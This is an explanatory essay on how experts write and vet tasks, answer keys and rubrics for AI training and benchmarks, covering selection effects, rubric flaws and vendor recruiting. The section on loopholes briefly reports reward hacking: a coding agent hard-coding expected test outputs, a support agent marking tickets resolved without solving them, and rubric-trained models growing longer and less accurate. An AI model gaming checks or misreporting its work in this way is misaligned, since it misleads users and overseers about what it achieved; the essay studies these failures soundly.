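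If authors revise as carefully as they write, *h* is 5% and the wrong share is 34%, the same as without reworking. But authors who persist will eventually get nearly all 1,000 drafts accepted instead of 144, so about 340 wrong keys get through instead of 49. If hurried revisions double the error rate to 10%, the wrong share among reworked tasks rises to 52%. The author also has little reason to look for the mistake, because the author wants the model to fail.

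Testing a draft on models can also remove errors, if writers read the responses and not just the score. At the workshop behind *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), many contributors corrected their questions, and sometimes their answers, after seeing the models' replies, even when the question had already qualified.

### Newer models are harder to defeat

Some evidence from training projects suggests that *f* is falling. The Information's *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* quotes an expert who wrote linguistics tasks for OpenAI. This expert could come up with three or four tasks a week that o3 couldn't do, but only one or two that GPT-5, released in August 2025, couldn't do.

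If the expert wrote as many drafts and made as many mistakes as before, a drop from 3.5 accepted tasks a week to 1.5 would multiply the share of accepted tasks with wrong answer keys by 2.3, from 9% to 22% or from 34% to 79%. The drop comes from one expert in one field, who may well have spent more time on each task and checked it better. Still, the direction is as expected, and models have improved a lot since GPT-5.

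More worryingly, authors may change what they write to make the models fail. HLE's second-round guide already had a category for questions that were "artificially difficult", such as those with large calculations that the models had to do without a calculator. An obvious way to make a task harder is to require a longer solution, which also gives the author more chances to make a mistake. If each step has a 1% chance of an error, a five-step solution is wrong 5% of the time and a 20-step solution 18% of the time. With *f* at 10%, going from five steps to 20 raises the share of wrong answer keys among the tasks that models fail from 34% to 68%, so assuming a constant *e* is too optimistic here.

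Task authors can also make a model fail through trick wording. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions in their corrected sets on which GPT-5.6 Sol got at most one of four attempts right, and the model's physics was often right. One question about particle diagrams asked for the sum of three symmetry factors, 48, 16 and 128. In all four attempts, the model found the three factors but added their reciprocals. On another question, it used a wavelength that the prompt excluded. An author who notices this pattern may start writing prompts with qualifiers that are easy to miss, and some of those prompts will be ambiguous to a careful human as well.

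### Do tasks that models fail have more flaws?

Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *BioEVAL*, using a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that bioengineering groups had written and reviewed. They selected the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly (at most three of 21) and 20 that all 21 models had answered correctly. They then shuffled the questions and asked 17 domain experts to judge them without knowing which set each came from. The experts recommended changing or removing 16 of the hard questions and 5 of the easy ones. If model failure were unrelated to flaws in the questions, a gap that large would occur about once in 800 tries.

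The individual votes show the same gap. Reviewers voted to keep easy questions 78% of the time and hard ones 36% of the time. In their comments, they blamed many of the failures on ambiguous phrasing, unclear superlatives such as "least important", or a second defensible answer. They mentioned a lack of specialist knowledge less often.

The experts could ask for a change to a question without showing that its key was wrong, and they recommended removing only two questions outright. They could probably tell which questions were difficult, and may have been more lenient with those they could answer easily. The people who wrote the questions had not been trying to defeat models. The test therefore supports the formula's premise that models fail flawed tasks more often than sound ones, but it can't show how requiring models to fail changes what people write.

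CMT-Benchmark allows a second comparison because Ansari and colleagues also audited the questions that the model had solved. Besides the 30 flawed questions, they found only two sound ones on which GPT-5.6 Sol was at fault. If those two were among the 14 that it never solved, then 12 of the 14 were flawed, compared with 18 of the 36 solved ones. (The paper doesn't confirm that both counts come from the same attempts.)

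On those numbers, the model failed 40% of the flawed questions and 10% of the sound ones. So *g* was well below 98%, presumably because many of the flaws were missing assumptions that the model could guess. If 5% of drafts were flawed, requiring that the model fail would, at these rates, result in 17% flawed tasks, about half the 34% for wrong keys alone. The requirement increases the share of flawed tasks for flaws of all kinds, but the largest increases occur only with errors that a model almost never reproduces.

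A vendor could find out whether requiring models to fail selects for wrong answer keys in its own tasks by having experts solve a random sample of drafts from before the model stage and another from after it. Vendors normally discard the drafts that models solve, so this would mean paying experts to check rejected work.

### Keeping hard tasks without keeping wrong keys

The requirement exists for a good reason. In the training method described earlier, the model learns from a task only if some attempts in a group succeed and others fail. With *n* independent attempts and a pass rate of *p*, the chance of a mixed group is

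$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

Training requires tasks that models fail sometimes but not always. With 16 attempts, a task that the model passes 98% of the time gives a mixed group only 28% of the time. A project without any difficulty requirement would spend most of its money on tasks like that, or on tasks that never give a mixed group. But the formula is symmetrical, so a task with a 2% pass rate is no better, and one with a pass rate of zero is useless for now.

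Several people Barber and Denain interviewed about real training tasks wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Such a minimum catches any wrong answer key that the model never matches, which covers most typing errors and arithmetic slips. It also rejects some sound tasks by chance, because a model with a true pass rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of failing all *n* attempts.

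| True pass rate | Rejected after 64 attempts | Rejected after 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 73% | 53% |
| 1% | 53% | 28% |
| 2% | 27% | 8% |
| 5% | 4% | 0.1% |

The same table applies to wrong keys if the pass rate is read as how often the model makes the author's mistake. A wrong key that the model matches 2% of the time has a 73% chance of being kept after 64 attempts and a 92% chance after 128. More attempts therefore keep more of the hard, sound tasks, but also more of the wrong keys that reflect a common misconception. These are the worst ones to keep, since training will reinforce the misconception. A sensible precaution is to read the attempt that matched the key. If only one in 128 did, a reviewer can compare its reasoning with the author's solution much faster than they could solve the task.

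Running 128 attempts would also cost $960, at the $7.50 per attempt implied by Mechanize's projection of computing costs. Many individual tasks cost that much to buy.

A minimum pass rate excludes every task the current model can't solve, including those that would become useful later. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the tasks at 0% become learnable as training proceeds. Another, the founder of a company that sells environments, would accept a task with a 0% pass rate only if a second expert had solved it without seeing the answer.

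The worst case in the first table has 19 sound tasks and 49 with wrong keys. If the second expert solves 80% of the sound tasks and repeats the author's mistake on 5% of the others, about 15 sound tasks and two or three wrong ones remain. The wrong share falls from 72% to 14%, but a fifth of the sound tasks are lost. If the tasks are so specialized that the second expert solves only half of the sound ones, the other half are lost and the wrong share is 21%. These success rates are made up, but the loss will always fall mainly on the hardest tasks, which are the reason for accepting tasks with a zero pass rate.

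A second expert is not always available. Ansari and colleagues left 14 CritPt challenges unaudited because they lacked specialists, and a compulsory blind solve would have removed those challenges, a fifth of the benchmark.

It matters that answer keys are checked after the models have failed, because removing the questions that models answer correctly can raise the share of wrong keys. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions, started with 68,214 questions that people had already verified. It removed duplicates and every question that any of four models answered correctly, which left 3,466, or 5%. The keys came from the source exams and are probably reliable, but if one in 200 was wrong, and all four models failed 98% of those questions, wrong keys would make up about 10% of the final set. Rechecking 3,466 questions also takes much less work than checking 68,214.

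A task deserves a second look when models agree on an answer other than the key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) explains that good models should often disagree with the key if it is wrong, and with one another if the question is badly written. So when all 64 attempts at a task fail, the key is more suspect if 60 of them give the same answer than if the answers are scattered. The developer already has these answers in its logs.

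*From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 questions in medical benchmarks that all twelve models missed. In one, two of the answer choices were cut off, and every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, while the correct answer in the key was to check the pulse. In another, a typing error had garbled the correct choice. No clinician reviewed the questions, so the paper describes them as candidates for review rather than confirmed errors.

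That caution is justified, because models also share mistakes. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tested 11 models on 2,537 questions about supporting students with challenging behavior. All 11 missed 17.5% of the questions, and on 40.3% of those they all picked the same wrong option. The paper treats this as a shared weakness, most common in questions about social difficulties. Deleting the questions on which all the models chose the same wrong option would remove about 180 questions, or 7% of the benchmark, and possibly the best evidence of a real blind spot. Using more models is of limited help. Ye and colleagues found that the strongest models tend to fail the same questions, and a majority vote of the top three scored 90%, no better than the best model.

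Models can also all disagree with the key on an item that has no right answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists 27 items on which every model in a panel disagreed with the reference judgment about which of two responses was better. In one, both responses correctly found where a line crosses a parabola, and they differed only in presentation. A reviewer would have to drop this item rather than correct its key.

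Deleting tasks because of agreement would therefore discard sound ones. Of the 20 questions that models found hardest in BioEVAL, deletion would have removed four that the experts wanted to keep as they stood. It would also have removed the question about symmetry factors, to which GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same wrong answer all four times. If agreement only triggers another expert review, no sound task need be lost, but someone has to pay for the review. In BioEVAL, one in five flags would have been a false alarm, which is a low rate for a check that needs no extra model runs.

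## What do careful experts still get wrong when they write tasks and rubrics?

Careful experts mostly err by leaving things out. Their prompts leave out assumptions that everyone in their field shares, and their rubrics don't cover mistakes they have never seen anyone make. Taking more care does little to fix either problem, because they don't notice that anything is missing. Nearly all the measurements below come from benchmarks or purpose-built tests. The one training experiment used public prompts and mostly model-written rubrics.

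### Errors in the task itself

Careful experts can leave out information they take for granted. Suppose an employment lawyer in California writes, "An engineer is leaving our client for a competitor. Can the client enforce the attached non-compete clause?" The correct answer, according to the lawyer, is no, because California voids almost all such clauses. A lawyer in Florida might well answer yes. The California lawyer works with one state's law every day and doesn't think to name the state. The CritPt question that left out its spin convention has the same flaw. One added sentence would fix either task once someone notices the omission.

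Experts also treat their usual method as the only one. Suppose a financial analyst writes a task asking for the present value of a project that pays $1 million a year for five years, discounted at 10%. If each payment arrives at the end of the year, the answer is $3.79 million. Many analysts assume that the money arrives evenly through the year and discount from the middle, which gives $3.98 million. Both methods are standard, but a grader with a 1% tolerance accepts only the answer from the method the task's writer used.

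Some answer keys are correct when written but later become wrong. In May 2024, a lawyer could correctly write that a federal rule was due to ban most American non-competes from September, but a court struck the rule down in August. That key is now wrong unless the prompt gives a date.

Trick questions are harder to judge, because a question with a catch can look deep to the person who thought of it. One question that Ansari and colleagues kept in their corrected physics sets concerns superconductivity and allows a parameter to be zero. At zero, electrons can't move between sites, so the material can't superconduct. GPT-5.6 Sol missed this in all four attempts. A physicist could defend the question as a test of checking limits, but someone who understands superconductivity well could easily miss the catch too. A question about an exploding projectile is better, because missing its catch is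 a mistake in physics rather than in reading. All four attempts applied a familiar rule about the center of mass to the places where the fragments land, although the fragments can land at different times.

### The curse of knowledge

Psychologists use the term "curse of knowledge" for the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something. In a 1990 Stanford experiment, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythms of well-known songs and predict how often listeners would recognize them. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, predicted that listeners would recognize half the songs. The listeners heard only the taps and recognized 3 songs out of 120.

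Experts also misjudge what beginners find hard. Pamela Hinds (1999) asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would need for a complex task. The most experienced people made the worst predictions because they underestimated the time, and techniques meant to correct this didn't help them much. Mitchell Nathan and Kenneth Koedinger (2000) found that high-school mathematics teachers expected students to find word problems harder than the equivalent equations, but students did better on the word problems.

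These findings only partly transfer to writing AI tasks. Unlike a novice, a language model has been trained on the textbooks and, as the CMT-Benchmark results suggest, can often guess an unstated convention. But if two conventions are equally common, knowledge of the field isn't enough to determine which one the author meant. Misjudging difficulty matters less here, because projects can measure it by running the models on the tasks.

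The tapping experiment probably applies better to reviewers than to models. But a reviewer from the author's own specialty has the same background knowledge, and so may not notice when the prompt leaves some of it out. Hinds found that people with intermediate experience best predicted how novices would perform, which suggests that a reviewer from a neighboring specialty might catch more. That is a guess, since none of these experiments involved people writing tasks for AI.

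### Flaws specific to rubrics

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways a rubric can fail, including vague wording, missing or duplicated criteria, needless rigidity and misplaced weights. The paper comes mainly from researchers at Snorkel AI, a data company.

The easiest of these mistakes is checking form instead of substance. In *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job*, Auriel describes contract rubrics that check whether the document has the expected sections and a suitable word count. Auriel blames authors who researched the field for an afternoon, and wants senior practitioners to write the criteria. But seniority isn't enough, since Auriel's own practitioner version includes the criterion that a clause "limits liability appropriately", which two lawyers could easily disagree about.

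Form can also dominate the scores when a rubric covers substance. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, re-examined a study in which three readers scored 24 AI-written and six student essays in Korean against 16 criteria. The AI essays averaged 18 points more out of 100 and got the maximum in all 72 of their spelling ratings. The students came first or tied for first on creativity and natural phrasing, where the readers agreed least. The AI essays may still have been better overall, and six student essays is a very small sample.

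Overlapping criteria reward the same merit twice. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports that the five criteria in its consulting rubric probably measure only two or three separate things. That inference relies on correlations, which would also appear if good consultants' reports were good in every respect. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) uses a cleaner test, which edits a response to pass one criterion and then checks whether its results on other criteria in the same rubric change too.

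Vague criteria make the score depend on the grader. In *Exposía* (2026), a study of university teaching, pairs of instructors used the same criteria to grade research proposals and peer reviews. Their agreement was 0.198 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was lowest for content, such as motivation and methodology. *Autorubric* (2026) found a similar problem with model graders. On expert-written rubrics for AI research questions, two models disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, but only 14 to 15% of those about depth or listing items.

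The criteria that graders apply most consistently tend to be the shallower ones, so a project that rewards authors for high agreement between graders will push them toward criteria that check for headings, counts and mentions. The remedy is to replace a criterion that asks for a judgment with criteria that check the specific facts a good judgment would rest on. This takes an expert much longer than using a vague word like "appropriately".

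### Rewriting a contract rubric

In the earlier task, a client is about to sign a software license and asks which terms to renegotiate. Suppose the emails also show that the client will store its payroll records in the software. A weak memo has four pages with neat headings and suggests changes to every clause. It warns that the supplier's limited liability "exposes the client to risk", gives the renewal terms correctly, and describes the foreign governing law as standard.

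| Original criterion | Weak memo | Problem | Replacement | Weak memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses clear headings (+5) | met | Checks only form | Names the liability cap as the most urgent term (+5) | not met |
| Identifies the limit on liability (+8) | met | Rewards a bare mention | States that the cap is three months' fees (+6) | not met |
| Explains that limited liability is a risk (+7) | met | Repeats the line above and ignores the payroll records | Recommends taking data breaches out of the cap (+10) | not met |
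| Gives appropriate advice on renewal (+6) | disputed | Too vague | States that the client must give 90 days' notice to prevent a two-year renewal (+6) | met |
| Covers every clause (+4) | met | Conflicts with the line below | Points out that the client's policy rules out foreign governing law (+5) | not met |
| Fits on one page (+4) | not met | Conflicts with the line above | Asks to renegotiate a term that the client's policy accepts (−4) | met |

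The weak memo scores 24 out of 34, or 71%, under the original rubric. If the grader counts stating the renewal terms as appropriate advice, the memo scores 88%. Another grader might insist that the memo should have asked for a shorter renewal.

Suppose a good lawyer writes a one-page memo on the terms that matter. It can't also cover every clause, so it scores 88% too. With a lenient grader, the two memos tie, so training doesn't favor the good one. Under the new rubric, the weak memo scores 6 out of 36, or 17%, and the good one scores 100%.

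The biggest improvement is the line about data breaches, which a practitioner would look for first after reading the emails. But under the new rubric, a memo could still meet every good criterion, falsely state that the client may terminate at any time, and lose no points for it.

### How good are expert-written rubrics?

Experts mostly accept one another's criteria. Akyürek and colleagues had an independent expert check each criterion in the finished PRBench rubrics and report 93.9% agreement. At that rate, a rubric of 20 criteria would contain about one that the second expert rejects. These rubrics had already been reviewed and edited, so first drafts were presumably worse. Checking whether each criterion is valid also doesn't show which criteria are missing.

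Omissions look far more common, though the evidence is weaker. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used five AI models to look for flaws in HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark with 1,135 physician-written criteria for 525 conversations. By majority vote, the models found a missing criterion in 89% of conversations and judged 56% of the criteria too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing. But the models rarely agreed on which criteria were flawed, and no clinician checked their verdicts. The benchmark also has only about two criteria per conversation, so a strict reader will nearly always find something to add.

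Choosing how many criteria to include in a rubric is difficult. In a pilot for *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, rubrics with too few criteria missed core content, and those with too many spread the score over minor details. Most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria.

Dixit and Hosseini also ran an experiment that depends less on the models' judgments. Many criteria gave full credit for meeting "at least one of the following". The researchers split each of these into separate lines, divided the points among them, and had the same grader mark the same responses again. Scores in the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points. In 52 of 219 such criteria, the response had met exactly one option and received all the points. A physician may have meant one option to be enough, so the experiment shows how much the wording affects scores, not how many criteria are wrong.

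Experts may be worse at weighting criteria than at wording them. Aich and colleagues had GPT-5.5 play a panel of five experts and judge which criteria in expert-written benchmark rubrics were essential, then compared those judgments with the rubrics' weights. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. Real experts might agree with the rubric writers rather than the simulated panel.

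### Two experts, or an expert and a model

Few studies compare rubrics that different experts wrote independently for the same task. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) did so for AI-generated clinical notes. Rankings from model-written rubrics matched those from a clinician's rubric about as closely as another clinician's did, or more closely, at roughly a thousandth of the cost. The paper cautions that two rubrics can produce the same ranking while emphasizing different things. That difference matters more in training, because the model will learn to satisfy whatever the chosen rubric emphasizes.

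*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference. It tested how often AI judges chose the response that people preferred in 1,147 pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly 58% of the time with its own rubrics and 85% with human-written ones. Across seven models, the gap ranged from 22 to 28 percentage points. Generated rubrics contained only 26 to 54% of the human criteria.

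One prompt asked for code to convert every possible database query from one language to another. Under the human-written rubric, the response had to admit that this was unrealistic. The model's rubric was based on a literal reading of "all the cases", so it rejected the honest response and accepted one that claimed too much.

The two results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues deliberately selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer or looked more polished. People also supplied both the preferences and the human-written rubrics, which favors those rubrics if people share assumptions that the models lack. Model-written rubrics may be adequate for ranking ordinary notes and still fail when an answer looks better than it is, and training will produce more such answers.

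When graders share a rubric, their agreement can also hide how much the scores depend on who wrote it. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), models' scores correlated at about 0.59 when they used identical rubrics, but at only 0.22 to 0.25 when each model wrote its own. High agreement between graders is therefore poor evidence that another expert would have written a similar rubric.

### Drafting with AI help

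Asking a model to look for gaps in a rubric can change what the rubric rewards. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested this with reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems. A report passed only if a judging model answered yes to every check. The hand-written checks passed 97% of correct reports. After Claude Opus reviewed and revised them four times, they passed 6% in one run and 11% in another. Many of the new checks required advice on fixing the weaknesses, which was not part of the task.

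Revision also removed useful checks. Another rubric included an open-ended check on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. Opus deleted it from nearly every version, calling it "the vague completeness check", and the share of unexpected omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in the other. Across all the experiments on this task, models deleted 186 checks, of which 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught and only two had ever failed a correct report.

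The rule that a report must pass every check exaggerates the damage. For a rubric that Opus wrote from scratch, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to 69%. Also, no human approved the changes, whereas an author in a real project would. Still, each addition looks sensible on its own, since few security experts would object to advice on fixing a problem. But if ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct answers, independently, only about 60% pass all ten.

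Agreement between graders won't reliably expose the problem. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics with AI increased agreement among judging models, but not between those models and people. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write all 2,593 criteria in *ResearchRubrics* from scratch, because someone who only checks an AI draft may anchor on it. This precaution is reasonable because an expert reading a plausible list is likely to check whether each line is true, and less likely to ask what a colleague would have written instead.

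AI help seems safer for cutting checks than for adding them. When Asgari and colleagues allowed Opus only to delete or merge the hand-written checks, the rubric worked as well as before with a third fewer checks. But on a separate set of summaries, merging made some checks longer and lowered performance by eight points. In one medical example from *Rubricon* (2026), adding ten criteria to a model-written rubric reduced its rank correlation with a physician's rubric from 0.63 to 0.53. Pruning three of the ten raised it to 0.68.

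Examples with verdicts helped more than any amount of self-review. After Opus saw 36 reports marked pass or fail, its own rubric passed over 80% of correct reports, up from 6%. An expert can probably mark 36 reports faster than they can fully explain what makes a report good.

### Loopholes that authors don't foresee

Experts learn what bad work looks like from students and junior colleagues, who aren't trying thousands of ways to satisfy a checklist. A junior lawyer who states the liability cap has usually understood the clause, but a model can learn to state it without understanding, because the statement alone earns the points. Auriel W gives two examples from other fields: a coding agent that writes the expected test outputs directly into its program, and a support agent that marks tickets as resolved without solving the customer's problem. A human support worker could do the same, but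 customers would complain and a manager would notice.

Even a careful author anticipates only some failures. The hand-written security rubrics caught all 60 reports with the kinds of flaws their author had planned for, but none of the 12 that omitted a weakness the author hadn't known about.

An author who reads only a few attempts at a task will probably miss a rare shortcut. If one attempt in 1,000 uses the shortcut, an author who reads ten has a 1% chance of seeing it. A training run that makes five passes through 1,000 similar tasks, with 16 attempts per task on each pass, produces 80,000 attempts. It would reward the shortcut about 80 times even if the model kept using it at the same rate, and the model would in fact learn to use it more often.

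*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a training experiment in which judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's medical answers on 86% of prompts. Without rubrics, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and only 9% went to checking facts or penalizing unwanted content. Models wrote those rubrics, but the physician-written ones in HealthBench, an earlier medical benchmark, have a similar imbalance, at 76% to 23%. The experiment doesn't prove that this imbalance caused the decline. The imbalance is understandable, though, since an expert can list what a good answer contains but not every way to spoil it.

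People often discover their criteria only while grading. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier work on this "criteria drift", in which standards shift as people see more outputs. Showing rubric writers some high-scoring attempts before they finish a rubric would help. Zhang and colleagues did the opposite and hid all responses from their rubric writers, so that no criterion would favor a particular answer. Writers could avoid that bias and still learn how models exploit loose criteria by first studying failed attempts that scored well on other tasks.

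## How are experts recruited and vetted, and does vetting predict good work?

Vetting probably helps, but only modestly. A vendor can usually tell whether applicants know their field, but a short interview and one trial task reveal little about how often they will make mistakes over the next hundred tasks. The accounts of recruiting below mostly concern private training projects, while the research on hiring concerns ordinary jobs and the flaw rates come from benchmarks.

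### Where authors come from

Vendors draw on very large pools of applicants. Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture-capital firm, reports that Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025 and had more than 30,000 active contractors in October 2025. Most of the five million people Foody counts in Mercor's network have therefore probably never written a task. Handshake started as a recruiting site for students and can reach 18 million students and alumni through more than 1,500 institutions. Vendors also pay for referrals, and one Mercor advertisement offered up to $240 for each. One founder told Barber and Denain that the large vendors are valuable mainly because "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a developer could.

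Developers that hire their own authors avoid the vendor's margin and keep their training priorities secret. They already employ specialists in some subjects, such as AI research. They also partner with software companies, as Anthropic has with Benchling on biology workflows. Barber and Denain think these partners often help create tasks, though the details are private.

Benchmark organizers can recruit through open calls. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), for example, could choose questions from their own specialties, and the offer of co-authorship gave them some reason to protect their reputations. A developer can't easily offer public credit for work on a secret training set. The flaw rates in HLE suggest that credit alone doesn't make people check their answers.

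### From CV to first task

Suppose the lawyer who wrote the contract-review task applies to a vendor. The lawyer's CV and bar admission are good evidence of legal knowledge, but they don't show whether the lawyer can write a prompt that other lawyers will read the same way, or a criterion that a grader can apply.

Some openings require much less than a professional license. In *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, Mercor advertises for people to write questions, answers and evaluation materials for training language models. Applicants need to be studying for a master's degree, have recently finished one, or have a bachelor's degree from a "prestigious institution" and two to three years' experience. An advertisement for insurance specialists, *Policy Administration Expert*, comes closer to describing the skill the job requires. In it, Mercor asks for people who can explain their reasoning and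 "encode it into deterministic rubrics".

An AI interviewer then questions the applicant. According to Mercor's *AI Interview*, most interviews last about 20 minutes, and software transcribes and evaluates the answers. The generalist advertisement lists only three minutes. Applicants can retake an interview up to three times, can't ask for a human interviewer, and keep their result for any later application that needs the same interview. The interview can show whether the lawyer can explain a liability cap, but probably not whether the lawyer would notice that a prompt doesn't name the state whose law applies.

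A paid trial is closer to the real work. Mercor's *Work Trial* describes a project-like assignment that usually takes four to six hours. Applicants must work alone, and the project lead reviews the result, but applicants get no individual feedback. A trial can show a reviewer a lot about habits that affect every task, such as writing vague criteria, but occasional mistakes are much harder to detect.

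Suppose half the applicants are careful and make flawed tasks 5% of the time, while the other half are careless and do so 20% of the time. If each writes one trial task and the reviewer rejects everyone whose task is flawed, careless applicants still make up 46% of those who pass. If each writes five tasks and a single flaw means rejection, that share falls to 30%, but the trial would take 20 to 30 hours. The reviewer also has to know the subject well enough to find the flaws.

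Before the lawyer joins a project, the vendor checks identity and history. Mercor's *ID Verification* requires a government ID and a short selfie video, usually again for each new offer. It says the separate background check covers employment and education, but Mercor's *Background Check* lists criminal records, professional discipline, lawsuits and watchlists, and doesn't mention degrees or past jobs. A clean record makes a lawyer more trustworthy but doesn't show that they can write a good rubric. Another vendor, iMerit, compares the applicant's ID, LinkedIn history and webcam footage, according to its *Profile Validity Policy*.

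Checks continue during the work. Under Mercor's *Account Security and Conduct*, software records working time and takes a few screenshots an hour while the timer runs. These records can reveal that someone is idle or has a chatbot open on the same screen, but not that they are using a chatbot on a phone or whether the expert's reasoning is sound.

### What research on hiring predicts

Psychologists judge a hiring method by its validity, which is the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores predict nothing, and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. For two decades the standard estimates came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues compare those estimates with their own lower ones.

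| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | How often the higher scorer performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

The last column converts the revised validity *r* into the chance that the higher scorer of two random applicants is also the better worker. If scores and performance follow a bell curve, this is

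$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

In a structured interview, the employer plans the questions and scores the answers by a fixed guide. This method picks the weaker of two candidates more than a third of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

The two sets of estimates differ mostly in how they correct for range restriction. If an employer hires only the top tenth of applicants on an interview with a validity of 0.42, the new employees will all have similar scores, and the correlation between their scores and their performance will be only about 0.19. Researchers who can study only the people who were hired therefore adjust the correlation upward. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers tested existing employees, who had almost never been hired using the method being studied. Sackett and colleagues argue that these studies needed little adjustment and that earlier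 summaries adjusted them heavily. Some psychologists dispute the revision, especially for intelligence tests.

The revised figures allow a rough estimate of how much vetting reduces errors. In the earlier example, 5% of drafts and 34% of accepted tasks have wrong keys. Suppose that authors' error rates have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and that a trial task predicts them as well as a work sample predicts job performance. Hiring only the top-scoring tenth of applicants on the trial would reduce the average error rate to about 3.6%, and the share of accepted tasks with wrong keys to 27%. Hiring the most experienced tenth would reduce that share only to 33%.

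The calculation uses a made-up spread in error rates and assumes that a vendor rejects nine applicants for each one it hires. Results also vary between jobs, and structured interviews have an estimated validity below 0.18 in about a tenth of settings. Still, the calculation suggests that reviewers will have to catch most of the wrong keys, however well the vendor chooses its authors.

The low figure for experience comes from comparing people who already do the same job, so it doesn't show that credentials are worthless to a vendor, who may be choosing between a physicist and someone who has never studied physics. Requiring a physics degree makes sense, though preferring a physicist with 30 years' experience to one with ten is harder to justify. The revised table has no row for degrees, but Schmidt and Hunter's estimate for years of education was only 0.10.

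The figure for structured interviews may not apply to AI-run ones. Sackett and colleagues note that their estimates don't cover newer methods, such as recorded video interviews, because there wasn't yet enough evidence. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023) points out that an interview is a method that can measure almost any kind of knowledge or skill. Asking a lawyer about contracts measures knowledge of contracts. An interview more relevant to writing tasks and rubrics might have the applicant identify what is missing from a flawed prompt, or write a criterion and then describe a bad answer that would satisfy it.

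Barber and Denain's interviewees also wanted more than subject knowledge. One founder valued skill at prompting, and a researcher wanted people who understood how customers use AI tools. Another researcher thought a heavy user of a coding assistant might know the limits of current models better than an AI researcher. A vendor that selects only for distinguished careers could easily miss these people.

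There is little direct evidence on whether vetting predicts good work in AI task writing. Contrary Research argues that better vetting leads to better placements, and that performance data from the people placed then improves matching, but it gives no figures for either claim. Mercor's guides to its interview and trial don't report how well the scores predict the quality of accepted tasks. The benchmark audits don't show whether vetting predicts good work either, because they have no comparison group of authors with weaker credentials.

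A vendor could test fairly cheaply whether its vetting predicts good work. It already has each author's interview and trial scores, so it would only need independent experts to audit a random sample of each author's tasks. It should also hire some applicants with middling scores for the test, because if everyone hired scored high, range restriction could make a useful interview look almost worthless.

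### When the vetted expert isn't the author

Identity checks are only useful if the person who passes them does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* identified at least 100 Facebook groups offering real or fake accounts, and about 40 of the groups were removed. The companies forbid reselling accounts, and Scale AI's internal records show that it fought such fraud and restricted users from some countries. This reporting covers data work in general, so it doesn't show how many people writing expert tasks are impostors.

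Mercor may have had more organized impostors. Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) cites several sources who said employees suspected North Korean operatives of using stolen credentials to get past identity checks. The suspicions are unconfirmed, but the method is well known. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), which covers remote work in general, warns that North Korean workers pay Americans to attend interviews and verify false identities, then sometimes subcontract the job to freelancers.

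A stand-in who can appear on camera once can probably do so again, so repeating the selfie check offers limited protection. The FBI recommends combining many weak signals throughout a person's employment, and warns that aggressive controls could exclude qualified applicants. Mercor now blocks anyone who signs in through a VPN, a service that hides the user's location, and allows no individual exceptions. This makes faking a location harder, but honest experts who use a VPN for privacy must also turn it off to sign in.

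Vendors' own staff can also bypass vetting. Forbes reports that the Mercor manager responsible for the Anthropic account recruited his father and brother as experts and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in "bonus payments". In Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*, a former employee says that the project needed PhD-level computer science and that the father, the only such expert the manager knew, did most of the work. Mercor fired the manager. Its spokesperson said that it had recovered the money and that customers lost nothing, and Anthropic declined to comment. The manager had a financial interest in the work of an expert he chose, on a project he managed. The father may well have been qualified, though, and neither article reports that his work was bad.

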